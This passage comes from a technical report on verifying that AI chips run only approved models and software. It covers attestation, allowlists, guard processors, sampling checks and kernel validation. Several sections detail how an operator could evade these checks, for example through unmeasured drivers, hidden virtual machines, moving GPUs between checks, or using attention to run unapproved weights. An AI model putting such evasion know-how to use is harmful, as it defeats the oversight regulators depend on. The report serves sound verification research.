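One solution, suggested by the kernel cache in Meta's list, is to compile the kernels in advance and approve the compiled code. But a runtime normally compiles any kernel it can't find in the cache, so either the operator must have no working compiler on the server, or the GPU must refuse kernels that aren't in the approved cache.

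Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a stricter measure, which prevents a server from creating any new executable code in memory. This kind of protection applies to code that the CPU runs. On a server with an NVIDIA GPU, the CPU doesn't run compiled GPU kernels, and the driver copies them to the GPU like any other data. The GPU's driver or firmware would therefore need a similar ban.

Compiling everything in advance should take little effort for a server that runs one model on one type of GPU. The kernel counts from Zhang and Ali-Eldin suggest that such a server needs several hundred blocks of GPU code. More varied workloads take more effort, because the operator must prepare kernels for each GPU generation and number format. The operator may also have to pad its work to fit the sizes it has prepared. If it has kernels only for batches of 128 and 256 requests, for example, a batch of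 130 has to use the larger one, leaving nearly half the slots empty.

Removing shells and debugging tools also makes faults harder to repair. As Apple notes, engineers at most cloud services respond to serious outages by logging in to the affected machines with broad privileges. Apple and Meta have both given this up. At Meta, a line from an application's text logs can leave a running server only if it matches a pattern on an approved list inside the image, and adding a pattern requires a code review. Engineers can also query a small, rate-limited diagnostic service. Both companies run large services this way, so an authority could reasonably require it of others.

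### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's system is the most complete full-stack allowlist in production for AI. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to process itself, and is designed to prevent anyone at Apple from reading them. The original version, from 2024, uses servers that Apple designed around its own chips, with an operating system cut down from iOS and macOS.

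Each server can run only the programs on a list that Apple has signed for that server. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads the list at start-up, and nothing can add to it afterwards. The same kind of integrity protection covers the operating system, the other code and the models. The servers have no remote shell, no interactive debugger and no general-purpose logging. They can send out only certain logs and measurements, in a form Apple has fixed and audited beforehand.

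Apple also publishes measurements of all the code in an append-only log, so it can't remove an entry without being detected. A phone encrypts its request so that only servers whose measurements match an entry in the log can read it. Apple promises to release the software within 90 days of its appearing in the log, or once relevant updates are available, if that is sooner. Researchers can then run a version of it on a Mac.

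Apple also checks the hardware. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. It inspects the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. The server does not receive the certificate that phones require until this inspection is complete.

These measures restrain Apple's employees more than they restrain Apple. The company holds the signing key, so it could approve new software that trains a model on the same servers. Phones would reject those servers if the software wasn't in the log, but a training run doesn't need phones. Outsiders may also have to wait up to 90 days after Apple logs software to see it, whereas under an approved-weight rule an authority would have to examine the software before anyone ran it.

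In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, as it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. These servers combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still approves all the software but no longer makes every layer of the hardware. To compensate, it keeps a ledger of all the machines in use, and for components that could expose user data, it requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors. It also verifies the host's software, whereas an ordinary confidential-computing service would treat the host as hostile and not verify its software. Apple planned to introduce the full set of protections gradually over the summer, so the first servers did not have all of them.

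*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) presents the platform as joint work by Apple and Google. According to Wondrasek, the companies have published the source code of the host software. Wondrasek also cites research that found Apple's builds were not reproducible, meaning outsiders can't compile the source code and get the same program. They have to inspect the compiled version, where a small malicious change is much harder to see.

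### WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil

Meta runs a strict allowlist on servers that use only other companies' chips, so a firm doesn't need to make its own hardware to do this. Meta submits a hash of each software component to a log maintained by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare confirms when Meta submitted the hash but doesn't judge whether the software is safe. Meta releases the code to eligible researchers but keeps the models and system prompts private.

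Hess and colleagues warned that in the version they examined, one engineer could have put malicious code into an image with little chance of anyone finding it, because some parts were built manually with no record of their source. Meta has since automated its builds and tied them to reviewed code, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the whole image when the audit ended. An authority that approves a hash of compiled software would face the same difficulty, so it needs either the means to rebuild that software or a good reason to trust whoever built it.

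Google also has a private AI service, and Tinfoil, a start-up, sells similarly private access to open-weight models. Gloria Z groups them with Apple and WhatsApp because in all four designs the user's software checks an attestation before sending any data, and the company gives outsiders some way to examine the code behind the attestation. She argues that this is good for regulators because companies are building, for commercial reasons, much of the technology regulators would need.

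Security may be another reason for developers to approve the whole stack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a recommendation from the research institute RAND for models that would be especially dangerous if stolen. It says developers should specify, audit and sign in advance all the code that runs alongside the weights in a trusted execution environment. A developer that followed this advice would already have most of a full-stack allowlist for its best models.

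### Game consoles

Game consoles have had closed software stacks for much longer than AI servers. Each game supplies programs that run on the console's GPU, and the console maker's signature on an approved game normally covers those programs too. Consoles are a harder test of a closed stack than servers in Apple's own buildings, because they sit in the homes of people who may want to bypass the restrictions.

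How long game consoles have kept hackers out varies widely. Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006, and hackers took about four years to find a way to run their own software on it freely. The Nintendo Switch, which uses an NVIDIA chip, lasted 13 months, until researchers published a flaw in its read-only start-up code in April 2018. Nintendo could not repair the flaw on consoles it had already sold. Microsoft's Xbox One came out in November 2013, and more than ten years passed before anyone published a way to run code with the privileges of its operating-system kernel.

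Some of the difference may come from what each company allowed owners to do. Sony originally let people install Linux on the PlayStation 3, and the US Air Force linked about 1,700 of the consoles into a supercomputer. Sony withdrew the option in April 2010, and the group that broke the console's security later that year gave the withdrawal as a motive. Microsoft lets Xbox owners run their own programs in a restricted mode. Three consoles are too few to prove anything, but an authority might do well to let researchers and hobbyists legally run harmless code.

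Most AI chips become obsolete within a decade, so ten years of protection would be enough for them, but thirteen months would not. If the start-up code of a popular GPU had a flaw like the one in the Switch, the rule would stop working for every unit already sold to an uncooperative operator, and the authority could do little except wait for those units to wear out.

### When the operator is the one to restrain

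In the strongest of these systems, one firm controls the chip, the software and the updates. This is true of Apple's original servers and mostly true of consoles. That firm can remove an operating system feature because the hardware no longer needs it, or sign an urgent fix the same day. An AI server usually contains parts from a CPU maker, a GPU maker, a server manufacturer, several open-source projects and a model developer, and each of them would have to follow the authority's process.

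The operator's interests matter even more. Apple and Meta want their checks to work, and pay outsiders to find faults in them. According to Wondrasek, Apple paid $150,000 for the configuration flaw. An operator who wanted to run an unapproved model would welcome a check that failed silently and would have no reason to report it. The authority would therefore have to test production machines itself, and would need the power to demand access to them.

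Game consoles are a closer comparison, because their makers restrict what the machine's owner can do with it. A modified console can also lose access to online games and new releases, whereas an inference server can work for years without any such service. Unless the chip needs a licence that expires, an operator can disconnect it from the network, keep an old software version with a known flaw, and use that flaw indefinitely.

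If the chip's maker holds the signing key, the authority depends on the maker to refuse software that its own customers want. If the authority holds the key, security fixes have to wait for a government office to sign them. The chip could require both signatures, but urgent fixes would then take even longer.

One compromise could let the maker approve an urgent fix on its own for 14 days while the authority reviews it. In that time, Gloria Z's example site of 10,000 GPUs could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, 12 times the limit in the draft treaty. The temporary approval would therefore have to exclude new kernels and anything else that could be used for a training run, but these are among the parts that most often need urgent fixes.

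## Proving to an outsider what ran on a GPU

An authority that has approved a software stack also needs to know whether a particular machine is running it. Inspectors can't watch 10,000 GPUs in person, and operators can falsify logs. Remote attestation instead provides evidence signed by the hardware. NVIDIA has supported it since its Hopper generation, as part of a confidential-computing mode that also encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA designed this mode to protect cloud customers from the company that owns the machines, but a regulator needs to know more than those customers do.

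### How the GPU's report works

NVIDIA publishes few technical details about the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it by intercepting the communication between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and comparing it with the company's patents. It works roughly like this:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a security processor on the GPU can use it.
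2. When the GPU starts, read-only code loads and checks the first firmware. The GPU combines its secret with firmware measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key, which signs reports.
3. A verifier, the program that checks the report, sends a random number. The GPU has to include it in the report, so the operator can't reuse an old one.
4. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The first vouches for the attestation key and the second for the individual chip. The other three lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies it, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
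5. The GPU returns the signed report. It has 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions and compares the records with the allowed values. A single mismatch fails the GPU.

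If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to accept work. The user makes this decision, so a failed check stops an operator only if other approved software enforces the result.

NVIDIA's reference files give the records generic names such as "Measurement_1", so an outsider can learn that a record has the value NVIDIA expects without learning which component it describes.

### What the report leaves out

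NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a verifier can conclude from the report. The current version has 31 detailed entries for each GPU, most of them about the validity of certificates and reference files. The rest include the chip's model and unique identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off, and whether the measurements match. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran* whether the report could identify the process. Going by the list, it can't, because no entry identifies a kernel, a process or an AI model.

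The report doesn't cover the whole driver. In another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user described modifying the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and the GPU still passed attestation. A reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The "driver" reference file therefore describes firmware that comes with the driver. An operator could alter the driver itself, which loads every GPU kernel, without changing the GPU's measurements.

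Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA, confirm the gap in *WarpGuard*. They write that the software that launches kernels never checks whether a kernel is the intended one. They also point out that GPU memory has no setting to mark a region as data only, so a GPU can execute bytes that a program wrote as data. A driver that checked kernels against an approved list at loading time would miss code that arrived this way.

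The WarpGuard system records each kernel launch, identifies the kernel by its contents, and checks whether the host program was allowed to start it at that point with those settings. It also traces the path each kernel takes through its own code. In tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, it detected the attempted attacks and slowed programs moderately. Such a record would be useful to a regulator, but WarpGuard relies on the operating system, the driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software. An operator might alter any of these, so the regulator would need another way to verify them.

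### The virtual machine's report

A program called a hypervisor divides a server into virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and it can normally read their memory. Recent Intel and AMD processors can run *confidential* virtual machines, encrypting their memory so that the hypervisor can't read it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode on the H100 requires a confidential virtual machine. The GPU's driver then runs inside the virtual machine, along with the runtime and the model.

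When such a machine starts, the CPU measures its initial contents. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes how AMD's version signs this measurement together with any data the virtual machine supplies. Intel's version, TDX, also has four registers that software can extend as it loads more components, as in the measured boot described earlier. If the measurements cover the driver, an altered driver produces a different report.

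Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* advises customers to turn on secure boot, which makes the virtual machine load only signed GPU drivers. That blocks the forum user's modified driver, but any official driver will still load whatever kernels a program gives it. To restrict kernels, the authority needs the measurement to cover the rest of the stack too, including a loader that loads only approved kernels.

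### Tying the two reports together

Genuine reports from a virtual machine and a GPU don't prove that the two were working together. An operator could take one report from an honest server and the other from a different server. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks of this general kind, in which someone combines valid attestations from several machines so that they appear to come from one.

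Intel's reports have 64 bytes of free space, which is enough for a hash. The approved software in the virtual machine can request the GPU's report, hash it, and put the hash in that space before the CPU signs its own report. If anyone later swaps the GPU's report for another, the hash won't match. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) uses the same space to nest the GPU's attestation inside the CPU's.

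The hash shows only that the virtual machine had this GPU's report. The approved driver completes the link between the virtual machine and the GPU by agreeing on secret keys with the GPU and using them to protect the commands it sends. This protection is incomplete. Gu and colleagues found that one channel encrypts the contents of management commands but leaves the queue's bookkeeping data exposed, so a hostile host might be able to repeat, drop or reorder the commands.

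Intel runs a service that checks the two reports in one request (Intel, 2026). It verifies the CPU's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and returns a single signed token with both results, for up to eight GPUs at a time. Intel warns that attesting the GPU alone isn't a complete solution. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, adds a field for whether the parts are provably bound to each other. The field can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and an authority should accept only "true".

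Suppose the approved virtual machine contains vLLM, a fixed set of kernels and a loader that accepts only model M. The CPU's report shows that this software started. The GPU's report shows that the chip has genuine firmware, and the link between them shows that the GPU took its commands from this virtual machine. Someone who has reviewed the software can then infer that the GPU ran M. The inference fails if the software has a bug that lets a user take control after launch, since the measurements would stay the same.

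| What an inspector wants to know | GPU report alone | GPU and virtual machine reports, tied together |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA GPU with NVIDIA's firmware? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the driver an approved one? | No | Yes, if the measurement covers it |
| Does the runtime accept only approved weights? | No | Yes, if someone has reviewed the measured software |
| Which kernels ran? | No | Only by inference from the software |
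| What else did the chip do that day? | No | No |

### A second, unreported environment

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. Each report describes one virtual machine, but the operator controls the hypervisor and can start another. Gloria Z calls this "the gaping hole in this plan". The second machine could run a different model, or the same model without monitoring, and the first machine's report would not change.

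Two confidential virtual machines probably can't share one GPU at the same time. Census Labs' *Challenging the boundaries of CC*, which evaluated Intel's and NVIDIA's systems together, found that the feature for splitting a GPU into several smaller ones was unavailable in confidential mode. For some multi-GPU servers, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list only one supported arrangement, in which a single virtual machine gets the GPUs and the switches between them.

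The hidden work would therefore have to use other GPUs, or the same GPU at another time. According to Gu and colleagues, a hostile host can move GPUs between virtual machines. A GPU could pass a check, spend the next hour on unapproved work, and return to the approved virtual machine before its next check, and both reports would be true. Kostal and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, saying that their token describes only the moment when the verifier collected the evidence.

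Small gaps matter because AI sites are large. At Gloria Z's example site of 10,000 GPUs, a hidden 1% of capacity would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOPs in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, if the chips ran at full speed. If they averaged 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for training, this would take about 290 days.

By the same numbers, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.32% of the site's capacity to keep hidden work below 10^24 FLOPs over a year, if that work ran at full speed. About four and a half minutes per GPU per day could go unaccounted for, or 27 seconds at a site with 100,000 GPUs.

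### Accounting for all the chip's time

The approved virtual machines could record when they hold each GPU. Every GPU has a unique identifier in its report, so inspectors with a list of the site's chips could look for missing hours. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU can delete its session keys and wipe its memory during a reset, before the host can see that memory. If every reassignment forced such a reset, the approved software could detect that its session had ended and log the gap. Engineers would have to build and test this, but it would use existing hardware features.

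Gaps would also have innocent causes. At the 10,000-GPU site, 0.32% of capacity is about 760 GPU-hours a day. If 1% of the GPUs are waiting for repair, they leave a gap of 2,400 GPU-hours a day, and inspectors need another way to confirm that those GPUs are idle. The list of chips also has to be complete, because inspectors wouldn't check the hours of a chip that isn't on it.

Another approach, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to add up the operations in all the work that a company has declared and inspectors have verified, then compare the total with what the chips could have done. Honest declarations can be far off because training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOPs might take 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors allow for this without checking the code, a company that doesn't repeat calculations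 could use a third of its chip time for something else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also raises a similar problem with efficiency. Suppose inspectors assume that a job runs at 40% of the chip's maximum speed and takes 100 hours. If the company's engineers reach 50%, the job takes 80 hours, leaving 20 hours that inspectors would wrongly count as part of the job.

Counters on the chip could settle such questions by measuring how much work the software does. But confidential mode, which lets inspectors verify the software, restricts these counters. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's profiling tool stops tracing kernels in this mode and that the usual fine-grained timers become unreliable. NVIDIA did this deliberately, because detailed measurements can leak private data.

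### Memory challenges

Inspectors can also test what a GPU's memory contains. Gloria Z suggests asking for a quick calculation on weights that the operator says are loaded. A GPU that has to fetch the weights from outside its own memory would miss the deadline. Reading a 43 GB model from a high-end GPU's memory takes about 0.02 seconds, while copying it from the host takes about 0.8 seconds at the 52 GB a second that Asad and Grunseid measured without encryption. A deadline of 0.1 seconds would distinguish the two cases if the calculation used all the weights.

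This test shows that the approved model is present, but an unapproved one could be in memory too. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a test in which the inspector sends enough random numbers to fill the entire memory and then asks for them back. Random numbers don't compress, so a GPU that had kept a hidden model would lack the space to store them all. Amodo tried this on a set of H200 GPUs and aims for a test that takes minutes. But the operating system and the hardware normally decide where data go, so a program can't simply write to every address, and a small part of the memory may be impossible to wipe.

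An operator could copy the hidden model to another device before a wipe and bring it back afterwards. The test therefore has to cover those devices too, or inspectors have to control what enters the GPU after the wipe. Wiping also interrupts the service, and a five-minute wipe every day would take up 0.35% of the chip's time, slightly more than the entire margin in the calculation above.

### Recomputing random samples

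Inspectors can check a company's declarations by rerunning a random sample of the work. If the company says that model M turned input X into output Y, inspectors can run M on X on a machine they trust and compare the results. If 1% of the declarations are false, checking 300 will find at least one false declaration with 95% probability, whether there are ten thousand declarations or a billion. If 0.1% are false, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same probability.

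Sampling tests only what the company has declared. To catch omissions, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes devices on the network cables that record all traffic. The devices give inspectors hashes of the data, while the company keeps the data itself. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the company has to produce the matching data and explain it by rerunning the work in an isolated room. Traffic that no declared job can reproduce is evidence of hidden work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes similar records but leaves undeclared chips to other methods.

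Cankaya designed this system for rival governments. It does not depend on trusted execution environments, because neither side is likely to trust the other's chip makers. It would use existing components, and Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to pass every random check, so a small sample can deter it. But a memory error or a fault in the checking software might also cause a failed match, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate one.

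Work that stays inside a single server never crosses the monitored cables. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes monitoring the memory instead, by adding a small chip under each memory stack in the accelerator. The chip could record the instructions the GPU receives and recheck random parts of the calculation. This would come closest to proving which kernels ran, but it requires new hardware.

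### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, compared confidential and ordinary runs on the same server with eight B200 GPUs, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
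| Inference on one GPU, with standard unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

When commands to the GPU cross an encrypted channel, the calculations still run at almost full speed, but each kernel takes about 12 microseconds longer to start. In one test, vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51 and cut speed by a third. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a group, as vLLM can partly do, removes most of this delay. In a simplified test program, encryption made a step take 2.4 times as long when the commands were sent separately, but only 4% longer when the GPU replayed the whole step as one.

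With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also takes time, and training sends a lot of it. H100 servers save this time by leaving the traffic unencrypted, so someone with access to the connections might read or change it. H100 servers otherwise behave similarly. Asad and Grunseid cite a separate H100 study that also traced the delay to the protected command channel rather than the encryption of large transfers.

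For a company that serves models, an overhead of a few per cent is modest, and many cloud customers will want the privacy anyway. A company that trains models would need roughly a tenth more chip time, which at a site with 10,000 GPUs is the work of about 1,000 GPUs.

### What the proof is worth against each operator

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated trusted execution environments of this kind. Rezabek and colleagues note that the makers do not promise to stop active tampering with the hardware. That exclusion is reasonable when attackers can reach the servers only over the internet, but under an approved-weight rule the likely attacker has physical access to them.

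Attestation has little effect on hobbyists. Intel's service lists only data-centre GPUs, and attestation can't check a gaming card that can't produce a report. A rule that relied on attestation would have to either exempt these cards or ban them from running large models.

A company could tamper with its own servers, but it would need skilled staff who kept quiet. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections would raise the risk of being caught. If the company rents its servers, the authority can also ask for proof of where they are. Rezabek and colleagues provide this by tying the virtual machine's report to a separate security chip that identifies the server, so that a report from a machine in someone's workshop won't pass for one from a guarded data centre. This helps only if the data centre's owner isn't involved in the tampering.

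A state that controlled the vendors' keys could forge reports without touching the hardware. Census Labs also found that outsiders can't independently verify the firmware the reports depend on. An American regulator might accept NVIDIA's signature as evidence about an American company, but the Chinese government would have less reason to accept it as evidence about the American government. Reports that required keys from vendors in both countries would be harder to forge, but inspectors would still have to visit the site to check that every chip was on the list.

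## Approving operations, properties or fixed hardware instead of exact programs

A list of exact hashes needs a new entry for every rewritten kernel, even if the mathematics stays the same. An authority could avoid much of that work by approving something that changes less often than code. It could approve the operations a chip performs, the commands an operator can give it, or a property that software can verify in any kernel. It could also require chips with a single model built into their circuits.

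### Declaring each operation

The guard processor from earlier sections is part of a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. In one version, developers declare what their software is doing and the guard checks the declarations. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guard assemble the declarations into a compute graph. Each entry lists an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a transfer to another chip, the data it used, and the data it produced. For the earlier toy layer, an entry might be "multiply W, from the file with this hash, by x, from the prompt, to get y".

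Because the entry doesn't mention the kernel, it could cover all of the huge number of matrix-multiplication kernels that CUTLASS can generate, as well as any new ones written by an AI. Petrie and Aarne expect a short list of operations to be enough, because accelerators are specialised. Google's AI chips, for example, mainly support tensor operations, basic arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials.

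A graph also shows how operations fit together, which nobody can learn by reading kernels one at a time. For the earlier toy training step, it would show that the chip multiplied an error by an input, subtracted the product from W, and used the new numbers as W on the next pass.

The authority could enforce an approved-weight rule this way by approving one graph for each model, together with the hash of the model's weights. An operator who used an unapproved matrix V in place of W would have to declare a block of data without an approved hash. If the operator disguised V as a prompt, the graph would show prompt data where the approved graph has weights.

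### Static and dynamic declarations

In a *static* declaration, the developer supplies the whole graph before the work starts, so the guard can refuse a forbidden job outright. The developer can instead make a *dynamic* declaration, recording each operation as the chip performs it, and the guard reviews the record at intervals. Forbidden work could run until the next review, but a guard that controls the chip's connections could hold back the results until it has reviewed the record.

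Static declarations suit a model that does the same calculation for every token. PyTorch and NVIDIA's CUDA can already record such a calculation as a graph, and vLLM's replay feature uses a recorded graph.

But in many large models, part of the calculation depends on results computed along the way. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The routing depends on the token's vector, which doesn't exist until the earlier layers have run. If a model has 32 such layers and each uses two of eight experts, there are 28 possible pairs per layer, so a single token can take any of 28^32, or about 2 × 10^46, routes. No standard static graph can specify in advance which route the token will take.

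The developer could make the graph static again by running all eight experts every time and multiplying the unwanted results by zero, but this would take four times as much arithmetic in those layers. As a compromise that needs less arithmetic, the authority could approve a template that leaves the router's choice blank. The chip would fill in the blanks as it ran, and the guard would check that the template allowed each choice.

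### Checking random pieces

A declaration is useful only if the guard can check it. If the accelerator is trusted to follow its instructions, the guard can do this by reading the kernels as they arrive. Otherwise, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guard recompute random pieces of the results and compare them with what the accelerator returned.

Suppose a fraction f of the declared operations are false. One random check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a true one and finding nothing. The probability that n independent checks all find nothing is (1 − f)^n, so the guard catches at least one false operation with probability

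1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose a chip runs 10 kernels a second and a guard checks one every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day. If 0.1% of the declarations are false, the guard has a 99.98% chance of catching at least one within a day. If only 0.01% are false, the chance is 58% in a day and 99.8% in a week.

Even at that rate, a small processor may be too slow to repeat whole operations. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOPs. Recomputing one entry of the result takes only 16,384 FLOPs, because it needs one row and one column. Checking one entry is enough to detect a different model, since replacing W with V would change nearly every entry, but it would almost certainly miss a change to a single entry.

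A method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s tests the whole product with little computation. The guard picks a random vector r and compares (WV)r with W(Vr). With the earlier matrices W = [[2, 0], [1, 3]] and V = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], the correct product is [[2, 4], [1, 5]]. For r = (1, −1), both calculations give (−2, −4). If the chip had returned a 6 instead of the 5, (WV)r would be (−2, −5) and the two results would differ. For the large matrices, this test takes about 4 × 10^8 FLOPs, roughly 2,700 times fewer than repeating the multiplication. Rounding complicates both methods, because two correct kernels can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers, so the guard has to accept small discrepancies.

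However, these checks, like inspectors' samples, miss undeclared work, which an operator could run between approved operations. The guard must therefore also monitor every kernel that reaches the chip, account for the chip's time, or block any outgoing data that a declared operation didn't produce. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks would leave gaps and that hidden state inside the accelerator could make results impossible to reproduce.

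### How much the guard has to record

Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator runs about 10 kernels a second and that the guard can describe each one in 1 KB. With 100,000 accelerators working on one job, the record grows by

10 × 1 KB × 100,000 = 1 GB a second.

With a million accelerators, the graph would grow by 10 GB a second, which is reportedly faster than a solid-state drive can write. Each guard could easily store its own chip's share, 10 KB a second, but not the whole graph, so the guards would have to divide up the analysis.

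Ten kernels a second looks far too low for inference. The runtime in Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test sent the GPU about 41,000 commands a second, over about 222 steps of text generation. If each command started one kernel, the record for 100,000 GPUs would grow by about 4 TB a second. But nearly every step repeats the same sequence of commands. If the guard instead wrote one 1 KB entry per step to record that the chip had followed an approved template, the record would grow by about 22 GB a second across all the GPUs, or 19 GB per GPU per day.

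Some rules, such as a limit on the total FLOPs behind any model, need only a running summary. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each guard kept a single total, A's guard would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each guard keeps a separate count for every chip that could have influenced its data, and sends the list with anything it passes on. When two counts for the same chip differ, it keeps the higher one. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 MB.

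This enforces a limit on training without approving any model or program. An operator could still try to export a partly trained model just below the limit and bring it back as fresh data with a count of zero. To slow this down, Petrie and Aarne suggest holding large amounts of unexplained data for about three months. With a limit of 10^26 FLOPs, reaching 10^27 would then take at least 30 months and ten restarts.

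### Access through a restricted interface

Petrie and Aarne also propose making the accelerator accessible only through an approved framework with a limited set of commands. An operator could have the chip multiply two matrices, but couldn't supply a kernel to do it. The framework could also allocate all the memory, require developers to state the size and number of layers of every model, and leave out commands that a forbidden job would need, such as any that make a loop depend on data.

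The authority would then approve only the framework and the kernels inside it. Developers could no longer do anything the framework's designers hadn't anticipated. A ban on data-dependent loops would rule out ordinary expert routing and affect text generation, which normally stops when the model produces an end token. If the framework always ran 1,000 steps, an answer that ended after 200 would waste 80% of them.

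Custom kernels would disappear too, so the framework would have to supply every operation for which companies like Meta now write their own.

How much work each command does also matters. Fast attention kernels compare tokens in small pieces without storing all the scores. A developer who had to build attention from separate multiplication and scaling commands might have to store the full table of scores. For one attention head with a context of 131,072 tokens, that table has about 17 billion entries and takes up 34 GB at 16 bits per entry. The framework would therefore need to offer attention as a single command, and probably add another command for each new variety that researchers invented.

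Even so, an operator could build an unapproved model out of permitted commands, because language models all use much the same operations. The command that multiplies W by x = (4, 5) will also multiply V by x, giving (14, 5). The framework could restrict its multiplication command to approved blocks, but attention has to combine data that nobody has approved, and an operator could use that operation to multiply V by x.

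Attention turns a list of scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, and then averages a list of vectors in those proportions. To calculate Vx, the operator supplies the columns of V, (1, 0) and (2, 1), as the vectors, and chooses inputs that make the scores ln 4 and ln 5. Attention converts the scores into the proportions 4/9 and 5/9. The average is

(4/9)(1, 0) + (5/9)(2, 1) = (14/9, 5/9),

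and multiplying by 9 gives (14, 5). A larger matrix would have to go through in pieces. The scoring step does no useful work and negative inputs need a second call, so the method takes about four times as much arithmetic as an ordinary multiplication. An operator with an unapproved model might well accept that.

The framework can block this route by offering only one command, which runs a named, approved model on some text. This is a sound rule for a company that serves finished models, but it removes most of the flexibility that made the framework attractive, because every new model architecture needs a new release of approved software.

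A framework also needs a lower layer, such as signed firmware or a guard processor, that stops people from bypassing the framework to reach the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting PyTorch rather than writing a new framework, but note that its code was not designed to be secure against its own users.

### Validating kernels automatically

An authority could also let operators write any kernels and have a program check each one. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this as long as the checker can reject kernels it can't analyze. In *Honeycomb*, Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built such a system for an AMD graphics card so that people who don't trust one another could safely run programs on the same GPU.

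Honeycomb's validator reads a kernel's machine code when a program loads it, and tries to prove three things:

- The kernel never reads a register before something has put a value in it.
- Every memory access stays within the regions the kernel is allowed to use.
- The kernel only ever jumps to legitimate points in its own code.

To check memory accesses, the validator works out a formula for each address. Take a kernel that fills an area of memory with one value, using 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread writes a 4-byte number at the address

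base + 4 × (256 × block + thread).

The blocks run from 0 to 127 and the threads from 0 to 255, so the last write starts 131,068 bytes after the base. The kernel is therefore safe if at least 131,072 bytes of permitted memory follow the base. The base isn't known in advance, so the validator records this requirement, and Honeycomb checks it each time the program launches the kernel.

Some kernels use a number stored in memory to decide which address to use next. The validator doesn't predict these addresses, so it rejects the kernel unless the developer adds a check that runs with it. Language models need few such checks because matrix multiplication reads memory in a regular pattern. Mai and colleagues needed none for BERT, an older language model. They added 44 checks to a program that trains a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, mainly in kernels that sort data.

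BERT ran 2% slower, and the training program ran no slower. Across all 23 programs tested, running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer, partly because Honeycomb used a different driver. Validating all 73 kernels in the training program took 162 milliseconds and is needed only once, when the program loads. Each launch of an empty kernel took about 12 microseconds longer, about the same delay as NVIDIA's confidential mode adds.

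The developers had to provide 1,529 conditions for the training program, most of them simple enough for a script to write. Getting PyTorch to use the validated kernels was harder than validating them.

This method would remove some of the most tedious entries from an authority's list. It checks the compiler's output, so nobody has to approve the compiler. The validator has about 12,000 lines of code, which a small team could review. Honeycomb also keeps kernels in memory that the kernels can't alter and launches only those it has validated, so an operator couldn't run new code disguised as data, which Lindenmeier and colleagues warn is possible on today's GPUs.

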